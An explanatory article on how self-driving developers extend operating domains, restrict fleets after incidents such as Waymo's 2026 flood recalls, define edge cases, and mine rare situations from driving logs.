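| From 1 September 2026 | Driverless rides for selected members of the public | Late summer |

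In early July, Waymo (2026) announced that it would soon begin driverless operation in Denver for employees. Chuang (2026) reported in *Waymo cars will land in Denver “soon”* that by late August dozens of cars had been carrying staff for more than a month, often returning empty, and that the planned service area covered most of the city. Waymo opened the service to the public on 1 September, starting with people who had downloaded the app and adding others on a rolling basis, according to Prentzel (2026) in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*.

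None of Waymo's driverless stages in Denver before the public launch fell in winter. The trips with staff supplied evidence about the city's junctions, cyclists and pick-up points, but none about driving in snow without a human at the wheel. Waymo had extended its ODD to a new map, but driving in snow would be a separate extension, and the launch left that open. Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, against less than five in Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city. According to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, the company did not say whether its cars would drive in snow, but did say that they are designed to come to a safe stop when conditions deteriorate.

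Detroit is a stage behind. Waymo (2025) announced its plans for the city in November 2025, citing earlier winter tests there. *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast, 2026) reported that driverless tests began downtown in October 2026. A month later, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) still described the local winter as a test to come for Waymo and for Tesla, whose robotaxis rely on cameras alone. At the start of December 2026, Waymo has driverless cars in two snowy cities, and it is unclear how much snow they will drive in without a human on board.

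### Adding night or a higher speed

Snow is awkward to add because it is seasonal. A developer that misses a winter, or gets one with little snow, may wait a year for the next chance to test on real streets, whereas it can test night driving every day. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, began commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, at first by day and in good weather, and added night driving that summer. A truck that repeats one motorway route also meets far fewer kinds of street than a robotaxi, so its developer can compare the same bends and slip roads by day and by night.

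Raising an automated driving system's top speed may not expose the car to anything new, but it gives the car less time to react. Mercedes-Benz raised the top speed of its Level 3 system in Germany from 60 to 95 km/h in early 2025. At the higher speed, the system worked only on motorways, in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle. Following another vehicle removes much of the difficulty, because that vehicle has already driven over the road the Mercedes is about to reach.

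Going from 60 to 95 km/h multiplies the braking distance by (95/60)<sup>2</sup>, or about 2.5, according to the braking formula above. A Level 3 car must also keep driving while the human takes over. If that takes ten seconds, the car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 264 metres at 95. It therefore has to detect the end of its ODD about 100 metres earlier, which may require better sensors or a better map as well as retraining.

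### Permission tied to the ODD

Developers also need permission to extend the ODD, and regulators differ in how closely they tie that permission to the ODD itself. Under a California testing permit that excludes snowstorms, a company cannot add them to its ODD just by releasing new software. Waymo's much broader permit let the company set most of its own weather limits. The state can also narrow the ODD. In November 2026 it temporarily barred Waymo from freeways after several incidents, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

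A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry passengers. Between July 2019 and August 2023 it admitted Waymo to four programmes, covering pilots and full deployment, with and without a driver. Waymo had to file a formal request, called an advice letter, to add a new vehicle, the Ojai, to its paid driverless service once the commission approved it. A company can thus need permission to change vehicles even when the streets and the weather stay the same.

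In the European Union, regulators must approve a type of vehicle before it enters service. As TNW explains, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 makes environmental limits part of the ODD that the authority approves, and vehicles must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when they reach its boundary. Waymo wants to start a service in Munich by late 2027, and whether its cars may drive there in snow will depend on that approval as well as the company's own judgement. For fully automated vehicles in small series, Germany's approval authority gives a maximum of 1,500 a year across the EU, which also limits how many vehicles an early mistake could affect.

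UN Regulation No. 157 is a narrower rule that covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It originally capped their speed at 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the cap to 130 km/h from January 2023. Mercedes then raised its system's top speed to 95 km/h, which is still below the new cap.

These permissions set an outer limit. An operator can keep its cars parked in weather its permit allows, and doing so is often its fastest safety measure.

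### Restriction as a safety tool

The risk from a hazard depends on how often the cars meet it and how often they then fail. Engineers call the first factor exposure and measure it per mile or per hour of driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet meets deep water on a fast road once every million miles and mishandles half of these encounters. That gives 0.5 failures per million miles. Retraining the model may lower the share it mishandles, but that takes time, and the developer has to show that the fix works. If the operator instead keeps its cars away from nine out of ten such roads when they flood, the rate falls to 0.05 per million miles, even if engineers have not changed the model or found out why the cars failed.

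Waymo used restriction in this way in the spring of 2026. It described the events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, where the water was too deep to drive through. The car detected that the stretch was flooded and might be impassable, but it slowed down and kept going. This happened in San Antonio, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*.

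The car had already detected the water, so better detection would have helped only if it had raised the software's confidence enough to make the car stop. The software only slowed the car, possibly because stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank.

On the same day, Waymo narrowed its "approved scope of operation" to exclude more conditions with an elevated risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. It used weather-related controls to restrict when the cars drive and map changes to restrict where. Waymo also paused all operations in San Antonio, according to Traffic Technology Today. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later.

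The recall covered 3,791 driving systems of the fifth and sixth generations, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. No car had to go to a workshop, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and had applied the restriction everywhere on 20 April, before it filed the recall. In its reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA treated the restriction as an interim remedy and required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one.

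### Where the restriction failed

A restriction works only if the operator can predict or detect the condition in time. In May, another Waymo car entered a flooded intersection in Atlanta, although the new limits were already in force. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Pauses Atlanta Service As Its Robotaxis Keep Driving Into Floods*, which quotes TechCrunch, Waymo said that heavy rain flooded the streets before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and that such alerts were one of several signals it relied on.

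The incident also shows a limit of the calculation above. Over a year, a restriction might keep cars away from 90% of floods, but the remaining 10% tend to be the sudden ones, which give the operator the least warning. An intersection may also fall outside a rule aimed at faster roads, though it is unclear from the available accounts whether this one did.

Waymo responded with cruder restrictions. It paused service in Atlanta, and also in Dallas and Houston because of severe weather in Texas (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). By 25 May it had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Waymo can suspend service across a city without knowing which streets will flood, but this also stops thousands of trips that would have gone well.

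It is unclear whether Waymo has since filed a final remedy for the flood recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that, for a separate recall over freeway construction zones, Waymo replaced a restriction with new software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. For flooding, the company was still relying on service suspensions in November. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that on 18 November several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets in the city and caused traffic jams. Waymo suspended service across the Bay Area that day, CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

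Five days later, Waymo paused service before a storm arrived. ABC News reports that the Bay Area pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday, 23 November, and that Waymo cited forecasts of severe rain, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories. Pausing early avoids having cars on the road when the water rises, but it depends on a good forecast, and the Atlanta storm had flooded the streets before any official alert.

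The better a pause keeps vehicles out of a condition, the fewer real examples the developer collects of what it would need to master before lifting the restriction. A fleet that stays parked during floods records very few of them, so the developer has to learn about deep water from test tracks, simulation and supervised drives.

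## What counts as an edge case, and how rare edge cases are

Researchers disagree about which situations count as edge cases in automated driving. Everyone who designs cars knows about floods, even though they are rare, but many edge cases are less obvious. In software engineering, an edge case has one extreme value and a corner case has several at once, but writers on automated driving mostly use the terms interchangeably.

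Take three examples. A person in a dinosaur costume walks into the road, low sun blinds a camera, and an ordinary cyclist rides out from behind a parked van. Whether each of them counts depends on the definition:

| An edge case is... | Person in a costume | Sun-blinded camera | Cyclist behind a van |
|---|---|---|---|
| an unpredictable object in a relevant place | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| an entry in a layered taxonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
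| something nearly absent from the training data | Yes, until the data includes enough costumes | Yes, until the data includes enough glare | Usually not |
| something that sets off unsafe behaviour | If the car misjudges the person | If the car depends on that camera | If the car passes the van too fast |

### Definitions based on the scene

The definition based on unpredictable objects comes from *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which proposes a detector that predicts the next video image and looks for relevant objects that don't match the prediction. The cyclist fits this definition well. The costumed person may not, since someone who has been in view for five seconds is fairly predictable whatever they are wearing. Glare doesn't fit because it isn't an object.

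Later researchers sorted corner cases by where they arise. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) defines five levels: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. A taxonomy by Heidecker and colleagues groups such levels into layers. The sensor layer covers problems such as dead pixels, the content layer strange objects and unfamiliar surroundings, and the temporal layer situations that only a sequence of images reveals. A separate method layer covers cases where a model reaches its limits, for instance because of gaps in its training data.

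*Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein et al., 2021) uses this taxonomy to classify almost the same three examples. A costumed pedestrian is an object-level anomaly, glare is a physical-level problem that affects much of the image, and a temporarily hidden pedestrian is a "risky scenario". The pedestrian is out of sight in the middle image of that sequence, so a description of that image alone would not mention one. The taxonomy helps in choosing a detection method, because a single image is enough to notice glare or a costume, while detecting a hidden road user requires video.

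But these categories largely reflect what people find strange. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) point out in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that one earlier classification treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Mercedes built Level 3 systems specifically for traffic jams.

### Definitions based on the training data

Schmidt and colleagues propose to define a corner case by the training data instead. An input *x* with correct label *y* is a corner case if its probability under the training set *D* is close to zero:

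$$P_D(x,y)\approx 0$$

Some researchers distinguish two types of corner case. In a semantic corner case, part of the image shows something new while the image as a whole looks familiar. In a covariate corner case, the whole image looks different but contains familiar things, as in fog or glare. A situation stops being a corner case once a developer adds enough examples of it to the training set.

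This makes the definition easier to apply to a particular model, but no two camera images are identical, so the probability depends on how similar two images must be to count as the same situation. Schmidt and colleagues measure this similarity using a network's internal features. The definition also doesn't clearly cover the person dressed as a dinosaur. The written description of the semantic type includes new variants of known categories, but its formula requires the label to be nearly absent from the data, and the correct label for that person is still "pedestrian".

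The cyclist case fits worst, because the training data may contain thousands of both parked vans and cyclists. Schmidt and colleagues regard such cases as problems of missing information and cautious behaviour, and leave them to future work.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, uses a similar definition in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, even if it is common on the road. A winter coat would be an edge case if a company had collected all its data in summer. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

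On this view, school buses can be an edge case. Tech Brew (2026) reports that many people in the industry would not call them one because they are relatively common, although Waymo's cars have had trouble driving around them. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it matters in practice because a developer that looks only for situations that are rare on the road will miss common ones that are rare in its data.

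Koopman also warns that an edge case can consist entirely of familiar things. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign may look much like a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The car should stop at the fixed sign and go when the way is clear, but it has to wait for the worker to turn the sign to "slow". A model can train on plenty of examples of people, poles and stop signs without learning this difference.

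### Triggering conditions and the four areas

In the safety standard ISO 21448, a triggering condition is one, such as a sheet of plywood, that exposes a weakness in a particular system and so leads to unsafe behaviour, no matter how strange the situation is. The weakness may lie in the specification, for example if it leaves out an unusual road sign, or in what the hardware and software can do.

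*Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025), a dissertation written at Volkswagen, describes a car that brakes hard because its classifier mistakes a gantry over the road for a wall. A vehicle following too closely then runs into the car. The gantry is the triggering condition, and the poor classifier is the weakness. The vehicle behind is neither, but the harm would not have occurred without it.

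Suppose a cyclist hidden by a parked van appears 10 metres ahead of the car on a dry road. At 30 mph, the car needs about 13 metres to brake to a stop, so it cannot avoid the cyclist by braking even if it detects them instantly. At 20 mph, it needs about 6 metres, which leaves nearly half a second to react. The useful fix is therefore to slow down near parked vans, since a better cyclist detector would make little difference.

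Triggering conditions vary between systems and can change between software versions of the same system. Zhu notes that sun glare may disable a camera-based system without affecting one that uses lidar. A sticker on a speed-limit sign is harmless to a car that gets speed limits from its map, but may become a triggering condition if a new release starts reading signs with a camera. A developer therefore cannot rely on another company's list of edge cases or on its own old one.

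The ISO (2022) standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous for the system and whether the developer knows about them. Area 1 contains known scenarios that are not hazardous, Area 2 known hazardous scenarios, Area 3 unknown hazardous scenarios, and Area 4 unknown scenarios that are not hazardous.

Finding a failure moves a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2, and a successful fix moves it to Area 1. A regression that no test catches puts it back in Area 3. Developers can list what is in Area 2, but they can only estimate statistically how much is left in Area 3. They can shrink both areas by narrowing the ODD.

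### Rare is not the same as hard

A rare sample is unlike most of the training data, and a hard sample is one that the current model gets wrong or is likely to get wrong. The two often coincide, but not always:

| Sample | How common | Current model | Would more examples help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead in daylight | Common | Right | Hardly |
| Vintage fire engine | Rare | Right, because it resembles other lorries | Hardly |
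| Person in a dinosaur costume | Rare | Wrong | Probably |
| Distant pedestrian, half hidden by a parked car | Common | Often wrong | Hardly |

*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) uses "rare" for errors due to a lack of training data and "hard" for errors due to ambiguity in the input itself, so its "hard" is narrower than the usual sense of a hard sample.

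Suppose a distant object reflects only five laser pulses, and that 60% of such faint clusters are pedestrians and 40% are posts. The best a model can do is to give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.6. Its average loss on these clusters is then

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.4\ln 0.4)\approx 0.67$$

and a million more examples would not lower it. By contrast, if a model gives the costumed person a probability of 0.1 of being a pedestrian, its loss is 2.3, and a few hundred suitable examples might remove most of that.

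Jiang and colleagues' experiments show how badly a shortage of data can affect the detection of rare objects. One detector was trained entirely on human-labeled data, while another got many of its labels from software. The two did about equally well on common vehicles, but on rarer ones, such as large vehicles, the first scored 60.2 and the second 43.6 on average precision, a measure of detection quality that runs up to 100.

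A developer that collects whatever its model gets wrong will collect many distant and half-hidden objects. No amount of training can fix these errors, because the sensor data is too ambiguous. The car can get clearer data by moving closer to the object or using a lidar that returns more points, and a cautious planner can slow the car down in the meantime.

### The heavy tail

Suppose a system fails once every 10,000 miles. The failures could come from 10 kinds of situation, each occurring once every 100,000 miles, or from 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every billion miles. The overall failure rate is the same, but the system would be much easier to improve in the first case.

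Imagine that the developer drives *m* miles and perfectly fixes every kind of failure it meets. If failures occur independently, a kind that occurs λ times per mile escapes notice with probability e<sup>−λ*m*</sup>. The remaining failure rate is the sum over all kinds:

$$R(m)=\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i m}$$

| Miles driven to find failures | Miles per failure afterwards, 10 kinds | Miles per failure afterwards, 100,000 kinds |
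|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 220 million | 10,010 |
| 100 million | Practically no failures | 11,050 |
| 1 billion | Practically no failures | 27,200 |

With 100,000 kinds of edge case, a million miles would produce about 100 failures, almost all different. Fixing every one of them would still leave 99.9% of the problem. Even fixing every failure found in Waymo's 200 million miles would only raise the average distance between failures from 10,000 miles to about 12,200.

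Koopman made the same comparison with larger numbers in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). If a system meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and there are 100,000 equally rare kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and fixing raises the interval to only 1.01 million miles. A distribution has a "heavy tail" when individually rare events make up so much of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a "drive/fail/fix" process may never make such a system acceptably safe.

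A real system probably has both a few frequent kinds of failure and many very rare ones. If each group caused half of the failures, fixing the problems found in the first million miles would nearly double the distance between failures, but fixing those found in the next million would barely increase it. Fast early progress is therefore poor evidence that later progress will be fast.

The argument shows what would happen if the tail were heavy, but doesn't establish that the tail is heavy. Koopman's own slide on the distribution has a question mark in its title. The calculation is also too optimistic in assuming that every fix works perfectly, and may be too pessimistic in assuming that each fix helps with only one kind of failure.

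### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the essential problem is the rarity of dangerous events, not the shape of the tail. Even without a heavy tail, these events would be so rare among the huge number of possible traffic situations that ordinary data would contain hardly any information about them. Safety-critical perception tasks often have more than a million common examples for each rare one, while existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios below a thousand. The shortage gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

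The mathematical part of their argument concerns the gradient, the direction in which training changes a model's parameters. Training estimates it by averaging over a batch of examples. Let *B* be the set of rare critical events, and suppose that routine examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Liu and Feng compare the variance of an estimate from all examples with that of one that sets the routine contributions to zero:

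$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}}\ \geq\ \frac{1}{P(B)}\,\sigma^2_{\text{rare}}$$

If one example in a million is critical, the routine examples make the estimate at least a million times noisier. Averaging away that noise would take about a million times as many examples. (Liu and Feng describe the growth as exponential, but only because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale.)

The result also depends on routine and critical examples producing gradients of similar size. This is plausible at the start of training, as the paper notes. Later, once the model handles routine driving well, routine examples should produce small gradients, and most of the noise should disappear.

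Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, give a reason why it might not. Routine driving often has several right answers, such as changing lanes now or a little later, but a recording contains only one of them. Even a perfect model therefore keeps getting pushed towards whichever answer the last driver happened to choose. In their simplified network, a rare case with probability *p* requires at least about

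$$T\approx\frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

training steps, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. If a case is ten times rarer, the network needs a hundred times as many steps, and has to see that case ten times as often.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work for Mobileye, which sells driving systems and advertises its own method for avoiding the problem in the same post. Their mathematics is clear, but the rare cases in their model have arbitrary, unrelated answers, so learning one cannot help with another. The model shows how slow learning could be without generalisation across rare cases, but it doesn't show that rare cases in real driving are unrelated.

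### Whether one fix can cover many kinds

Liu and Feng suggest better generalisation and reasoning as one possible solution. People learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, and most cope with a costumed pedestrian without having practised it. Models trained on large amounts of text and images may bring similar general knowledge to driving, though Liu and Feng caution that these models sometimes produce false information.

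Suppose the 100,000 kinds of failure in the heavy-tail calculation belong to 100 families of 1,000, and that fixing one member fixes its whole family. Each family then causes a failure once every million miles. After 10 million miles of driving and fixing, the system would fail about once every 220 million miles. If each fix removed only one kind of failure, the system would still fail about once every 10,100 miles.

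So the number of kinds of edge case depends on the model as well as the road. A model that has to learn each costume separately faces a much longer tail than one that has learned to recognise people by how they move. Koopman doubts that generalisation will solve the problem in the foreseeable future, partly because many edge cases are combinations of ordinary things whose meaning depends on context. The stop-sign example partly supports him, since a model could recognise every object in the scene and still do the wrong thing. Experiments are needed to show how much fixing one edge case helps with others.

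### A catalogue of real hazards

*Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026), a paper for an international vehicle-safety conference, gives some evidence of how varied hazards are. Czarnecki compiled a catalogue of 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images, mostly from the United States and Canada. Many come from dashcams, and the rest from other cameras, such as phones and doorbells.

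He started from a structured list of things found on and around roads, and combined its entries with words such as "exploding", "unsecured" and "misleading". For example, "exploding" and "manhole" gives an exploding manhole, which is a real hazard. With help from GPT-4 and GPT-5, he produced about 100 conditions this way. He found the other 250 or so while searching for and studying recordings. So an expert working systematically with language models missed most of what later went into the catalogue, although some of the later entries may just be finer subdivisions of earlier ones.

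The catalogue includes costumed pedestrians, sun glare and road users hidden behind other vehicles. Its entry for a pedestrian carrying an unusual object would cover the man with the sheet of plywood. But it also lists speeding, tailgating and failure to signal, which are not rare. Czarnecki expects many of the conditions to challenge current robotaxis, but he did not test any.

Researchers also cannot use the catalogue to estimate how heavy the tail is. People upload recordings because they are striking, so the recordings are useful for finding unusual hazards but a poor basis for estimating how often those hazards occur. Czarnecki notes that videos of people riding on the outside of cars are easy to find, but hardly anyone has filmed an earthquake while crossing a bridge. The total of 347 also depends on how finely he divided the hazards.

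Exposure to edge cases also varies greatly by location. New York's fire department responded to manhole explosions nearly 4,000 times between 2009 and 2018, or about once a day. A robotaxi company could drive for years in a city with newer cables without recording one, then encounter them regularly after extending its ODD to New York.

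## Finding edge cases in recorded driving

After a fleet has recorded a rare event, someone still has to find it in the logs. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for rare situations, such as cyclists losing control, furniture in the road or uniformed people directing traffic. If the cars averaged 25 mph, one person working full time would need almost 130 years to watch it all. Software selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept 30% of those, or roughly 2,100 miles, about 0.03% of the total.

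The software for such searches falls into four families:

| Family | Input | Score | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event triggers | Braking, steering, takeovers | Whether a rule fires | A clip around the event | Danger that changes nobody's driving |
| Uncertainty | The model's own probabilities | Doubt, or disagreement between models | A ranking of images | Errors the models are sure about |
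| Distance and density | The model's internal features | How far an example is from the others | A ranking of objects or clips | Familiar-looking situations, undetected objects |
| Text search | Object tracks, images and a description | Whether a clip matches | Matching clips, with times | Anything nobody thinks to describe |

*A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes online detection, which runs in the car, from offline detection, which runs on stored data. Online detection saves the developer from storing millions of miles of ordinary driving, but any data it discards is lost. Offline detection allows a more thorough search, which the developer can repeat whenever the model changes.

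### Event triggers

The simplest trigger saves a clip whenever a measurement crosses a threshold, such as braking harder than 4 m/s². It needs hardly any computing power, so every car in a fleet can run it. But a low threshold fills storage with clips of cars stopping at red lights, and a high one misses close calls that ended with a gentle swerve. A braking trigger would catch a car that brakes late for the man with the sheet of plywood, but not one that passes just behind him without having detected him.

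A takeover is more informative because a human decided that the system was doing badly. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected takeovers from production vehicles driving under human supervision in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars recorded from 30 seconds before each takeover to 30 seconds after it, and saved the model's plans. After discarding faulty recordings, the group had 11,162 clips. About 36% of the raw takeovers concerned navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% obstacles. Many of the navigation cases, such as a missed right turn, were probably inconvenient rather than dangerous.

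Drivers also take over needlessly or too late, so their response is not always worth copying, even when the takeover marks a useful moment for training. When the group trained the model only to imitate the recordings, its success rate in 587 reconstructed test scenarios rose from 70.9% to 75.3%, but it became slightly worse at handling vehicles that cut in. The rate reached 81.6% when the group added earlier versions of the human corrections and variations of the model's own plans, and had a second model pick the best target for the seconds before each takeover. In these tests, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths regardless of what the car did.

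A developer also loses this trigger once it succeeds, since a driverless car has nobody on board to take over.

In the shadow mode of Tesla's "data engine", the car saves moments when the silently running software and the driver disagree, so no takeover is needed. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and the driver brakes at 3 m/s². After three seconds the car has covered 31.5 metres, but the model had planned to hold its speed and cover 45. If the threshold is 5 metres, the gap of 13.5 metres triggers a recording. If the model had planned to brake at 2 m/s², the gap would have been 4.5 metres and the car would have saved nothing.

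Many disagreements between the driver and the silent model are harmless. When a driver pulls into a petrol station, the car's path can differ greatly from the model's plan although neither was wrong. More seriously, the comparison doesn't flag cases where both fail to detect a cyclist, because their plans agree. And because the model never controls the car, the recording doesn't show what would have happened if it had.

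In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles in a simulator, so that the model in training drives and an expert program monitors it. The expert takes over for 2.5 seconds if the model fails to slow down within half a second of the expert's signal to do so, if a collision is less than a second away at constant velocity, or if the car gets stuck in dense traffic after missing its chances to change lanes. At 30 mph, a car covers about 13 metres in a second, which is also roughly its braking distance on a dry road. For a stationary obstacle, the collision trigger therefore fires at about the last moment when braking could prevent a crash. The group also saves the second before the takeover, and this late trigger is one reason to do so. The expert can apply such exact rules because the simulator gives it the true state of the scene, which no car on a real road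 has.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

Instead of waiting for an event, a developer can run the model over stored images and look for doubt. Suppose a detector gives a probability *p* that a certain patch of an image contains a person. Its entropy is

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This is largest, at 0.69, when *p* is 0.5, and falls to 0.06 when *p* is 0.99 or 0.01.

Entropy alone cannot separate an ambiguous image from one that the model has not learned to interpret. For that, developers train several models on the same task, called an ensemble, and compare their answers. If *E* models give the probabilities *p<sub>e</sub>*, with average *p̄*, their mutual information is

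$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}H(p_e)$$

It is high when each model is fairly sure of its answer but the answers differ. Here are three invented cases with four models:

| What the patch shows | Probabilities of "person" | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faint shape far away | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A person in a dinosaur costume | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
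| A man behind a sheet of plywood | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |

Entropy ranks the first two cases equally. Mutual information ranks the costume higher, because the models have learned to make different predictions about it and a label would resolve the disagreement. Both scores rank the man behind the plywood last, although he is the only person all four models miss.

### NVIDIA's trial with night-time images

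*Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020), a study at NVIDIA, tested whether using such scores to choose training images works better than having experts choose them. In active learning, a model helps choose the examples that people label. Earlier studies of active learning for object detection had used a few thousand images, mostly from collections already selected for being informative.

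The group began with 847,000 images from an internal dataset. It trained an ensemble of six detectors on 100,000 random images, used them to score the rest, and added the 200,000 with the highest mutual information. The retrained detector scored 75.3 on a weighted version of average precision, compared with 73.4 with 200,000 random images and 68.0 with the images the ensemble was most certain about. Selecting images by the entropy of whole detected boxes gave a slightly better result, 75.7, but this method favoured crowded scenes, so the group would have had to label 7.1 million boxes instead of 4.8 million.

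The main trial focused on pedestrians and cyclists at night, who were rare in the existing training data. The group used recording metadata to shortlist two million unlabelled night images. An ensemble of eight detectors then picked 19,000 of them, alternating between people and bicycles, while experts picked another 19,000 by hand. The group labelled both sets, held back a tenth of each for testing, and trained two detectors, each on the old data plus one of the new sets. It repeated this with three different splits.

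This table gives the improvement over the old detector, in per cent:

| Images added to training | Tested on | Bicycle | Person | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' choice | Both test sets | 1.36 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble's choice | Both test sets | 5.94 | 3.28 | 1.07 |
| Experts' choice | Experts' test set only | 2.28 | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| Ensemble's choice | Experts' test set only | 3.18 | 1.35 | 0.28 |

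On the combined test images, the ensemble's choices improved detection of both bicycles and people about four times as much as the experts' choices did. But the ensemble had selected half of those images, so that half resembled its detector's training images. On the experts' test images, the ensemble did clearly better for bicycles, but the two methods were practically equal for people.

The second comparison may have favoured the experts in turn, because they tended to choose runs of neighbouring frames from the same video. If the split put some of those frames in the training set and others in the test set, the experts' detector had been trained on near-copies of its test images. A random sample of night driving would have been a fairer test than either comparison. The trial does show that software could match experts on a pool of two million images, at nearly the same labelling cost, without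 anyone looking through them.

Haussmann and colleagues also ran the new detectors on the old test set, where they performed about the same as the old detector. A developer with only that test would have concluded that neither set of night images had helped.

Neighbouring frames are a problem for software as well, because if one frame confuses the ensemble, the next usually does too. In a smaller experiment with batches of 10,000 images, the group therefore also required the selected images to differ from one another. The best method of this kind scored 71.3, against 70.4 for taking the most uncertain images and 69.7 for choosing at random.

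### Distance from everything else

Distance-based methods look for recordings unlike the rest, without using the model's uncertainty. Sonntag, Vater and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Detecting Edge Cases from Trajectory Datasets Using Deep Learning Based Outlier Detection*, using drone recordings of seven entrances and exits on German motorways. They treated each of 50,000 vehicles in turn as the car of interest and cut its journey into segments of up to ten seconds, such as a lane change or a stretch behind a lorry. This gave about 100,000 segments.

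One network took the data for each moment, including lane markings and the positions and speeds of vehicles within 50 metres, and compressed it into 64 numbers. A second network compressed the sequence of moments into a single point. A segment's score was the distance from its point to its tenth-nearest neighbour. Using the tenth rather than the nearest makes sense because one strange manoeuvre can appear in several segments, once for each car nearby, and the short distances between those segments would otherwise make them look normal.

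Only about 15 segments scored above 0.35. Two were errors in the dataset: a vehicle that appeared to reverse at high speed, and a single vehicle recorded as two overlapping ones. Others were real. A lorry left the motorway, changed course and drove slowly back onto it from the exit lane. A car moved from the left lane across several lanes and a solid line, then stopped in the emergency lane.

The group then showed 21 developers of automated driving 25 clips, 15 of them high-scoring segments that weren't dataset errors and ten chosen at random. The developers rated most of the random clips as fairly normal, while their ratings of the high-scoring ones were spread fairly evenly from "normal" to "very unusual". About 80% said the 25 clips included at least one edge case, and around half named the car in the emergency lane.

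The method found segments that were more unusual than random ones, but experts considered several of its top 15 ordinary. The test was also easy to pass, because it required only that at least one of 25 clips be an edge case. Sonntag and colleagues did not run an ADS on the segments, so we don't know which ones it would have handled badly. They also could not determine how many edge cases remained among the other 99,985 segments.

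### Waymo's rare-example mining

Jiang and colleagues used density instead of distance, and scored rarity separately from difficulty. They first trained a detector on a fully labelled tenth of the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of 1,150 scenes lasting 20 seconds each. For every object it detected, they extracted the detector's internal features and passed them to a normalizing flow. This is a network that reshapes a complicated distribution into a simple bell-shaped one through reversible steps, which makes it possible to calculate the density at any point. If the flow turns the features *x* into *z*, the rarity score is

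$$r=-\ln p(x)=-\ln p(z)-\ln\left|\det\frac{dz}{dx}\right|$$

Suppose the only feature were a vehicle's length, with an average of 4.5 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The flow would then be *z* = (*x* − 4.5)/0.5. An average car would score 0.2, a 6-metre van would score 4.7, and a 12-metre bus would score about 113.

They also tried a second method, which measured how much the confidence of five detectors varied. They then discarded objects more than 50 metres away or with few lidar points, since more data would not resolve those. Each method could choose 1,268 object tracks, about 3% of those not yet labelled. (A track follows one object through a recording.) To check the selections, the group counted vehicles longer than seven metres, which are rare in the dataset:

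| Selection method | Share of large vehicles |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement between five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, without distant or faint objects | 24.6% |
| Density | 30.6% |
| Density, without distant or faint objects | 31.9% |

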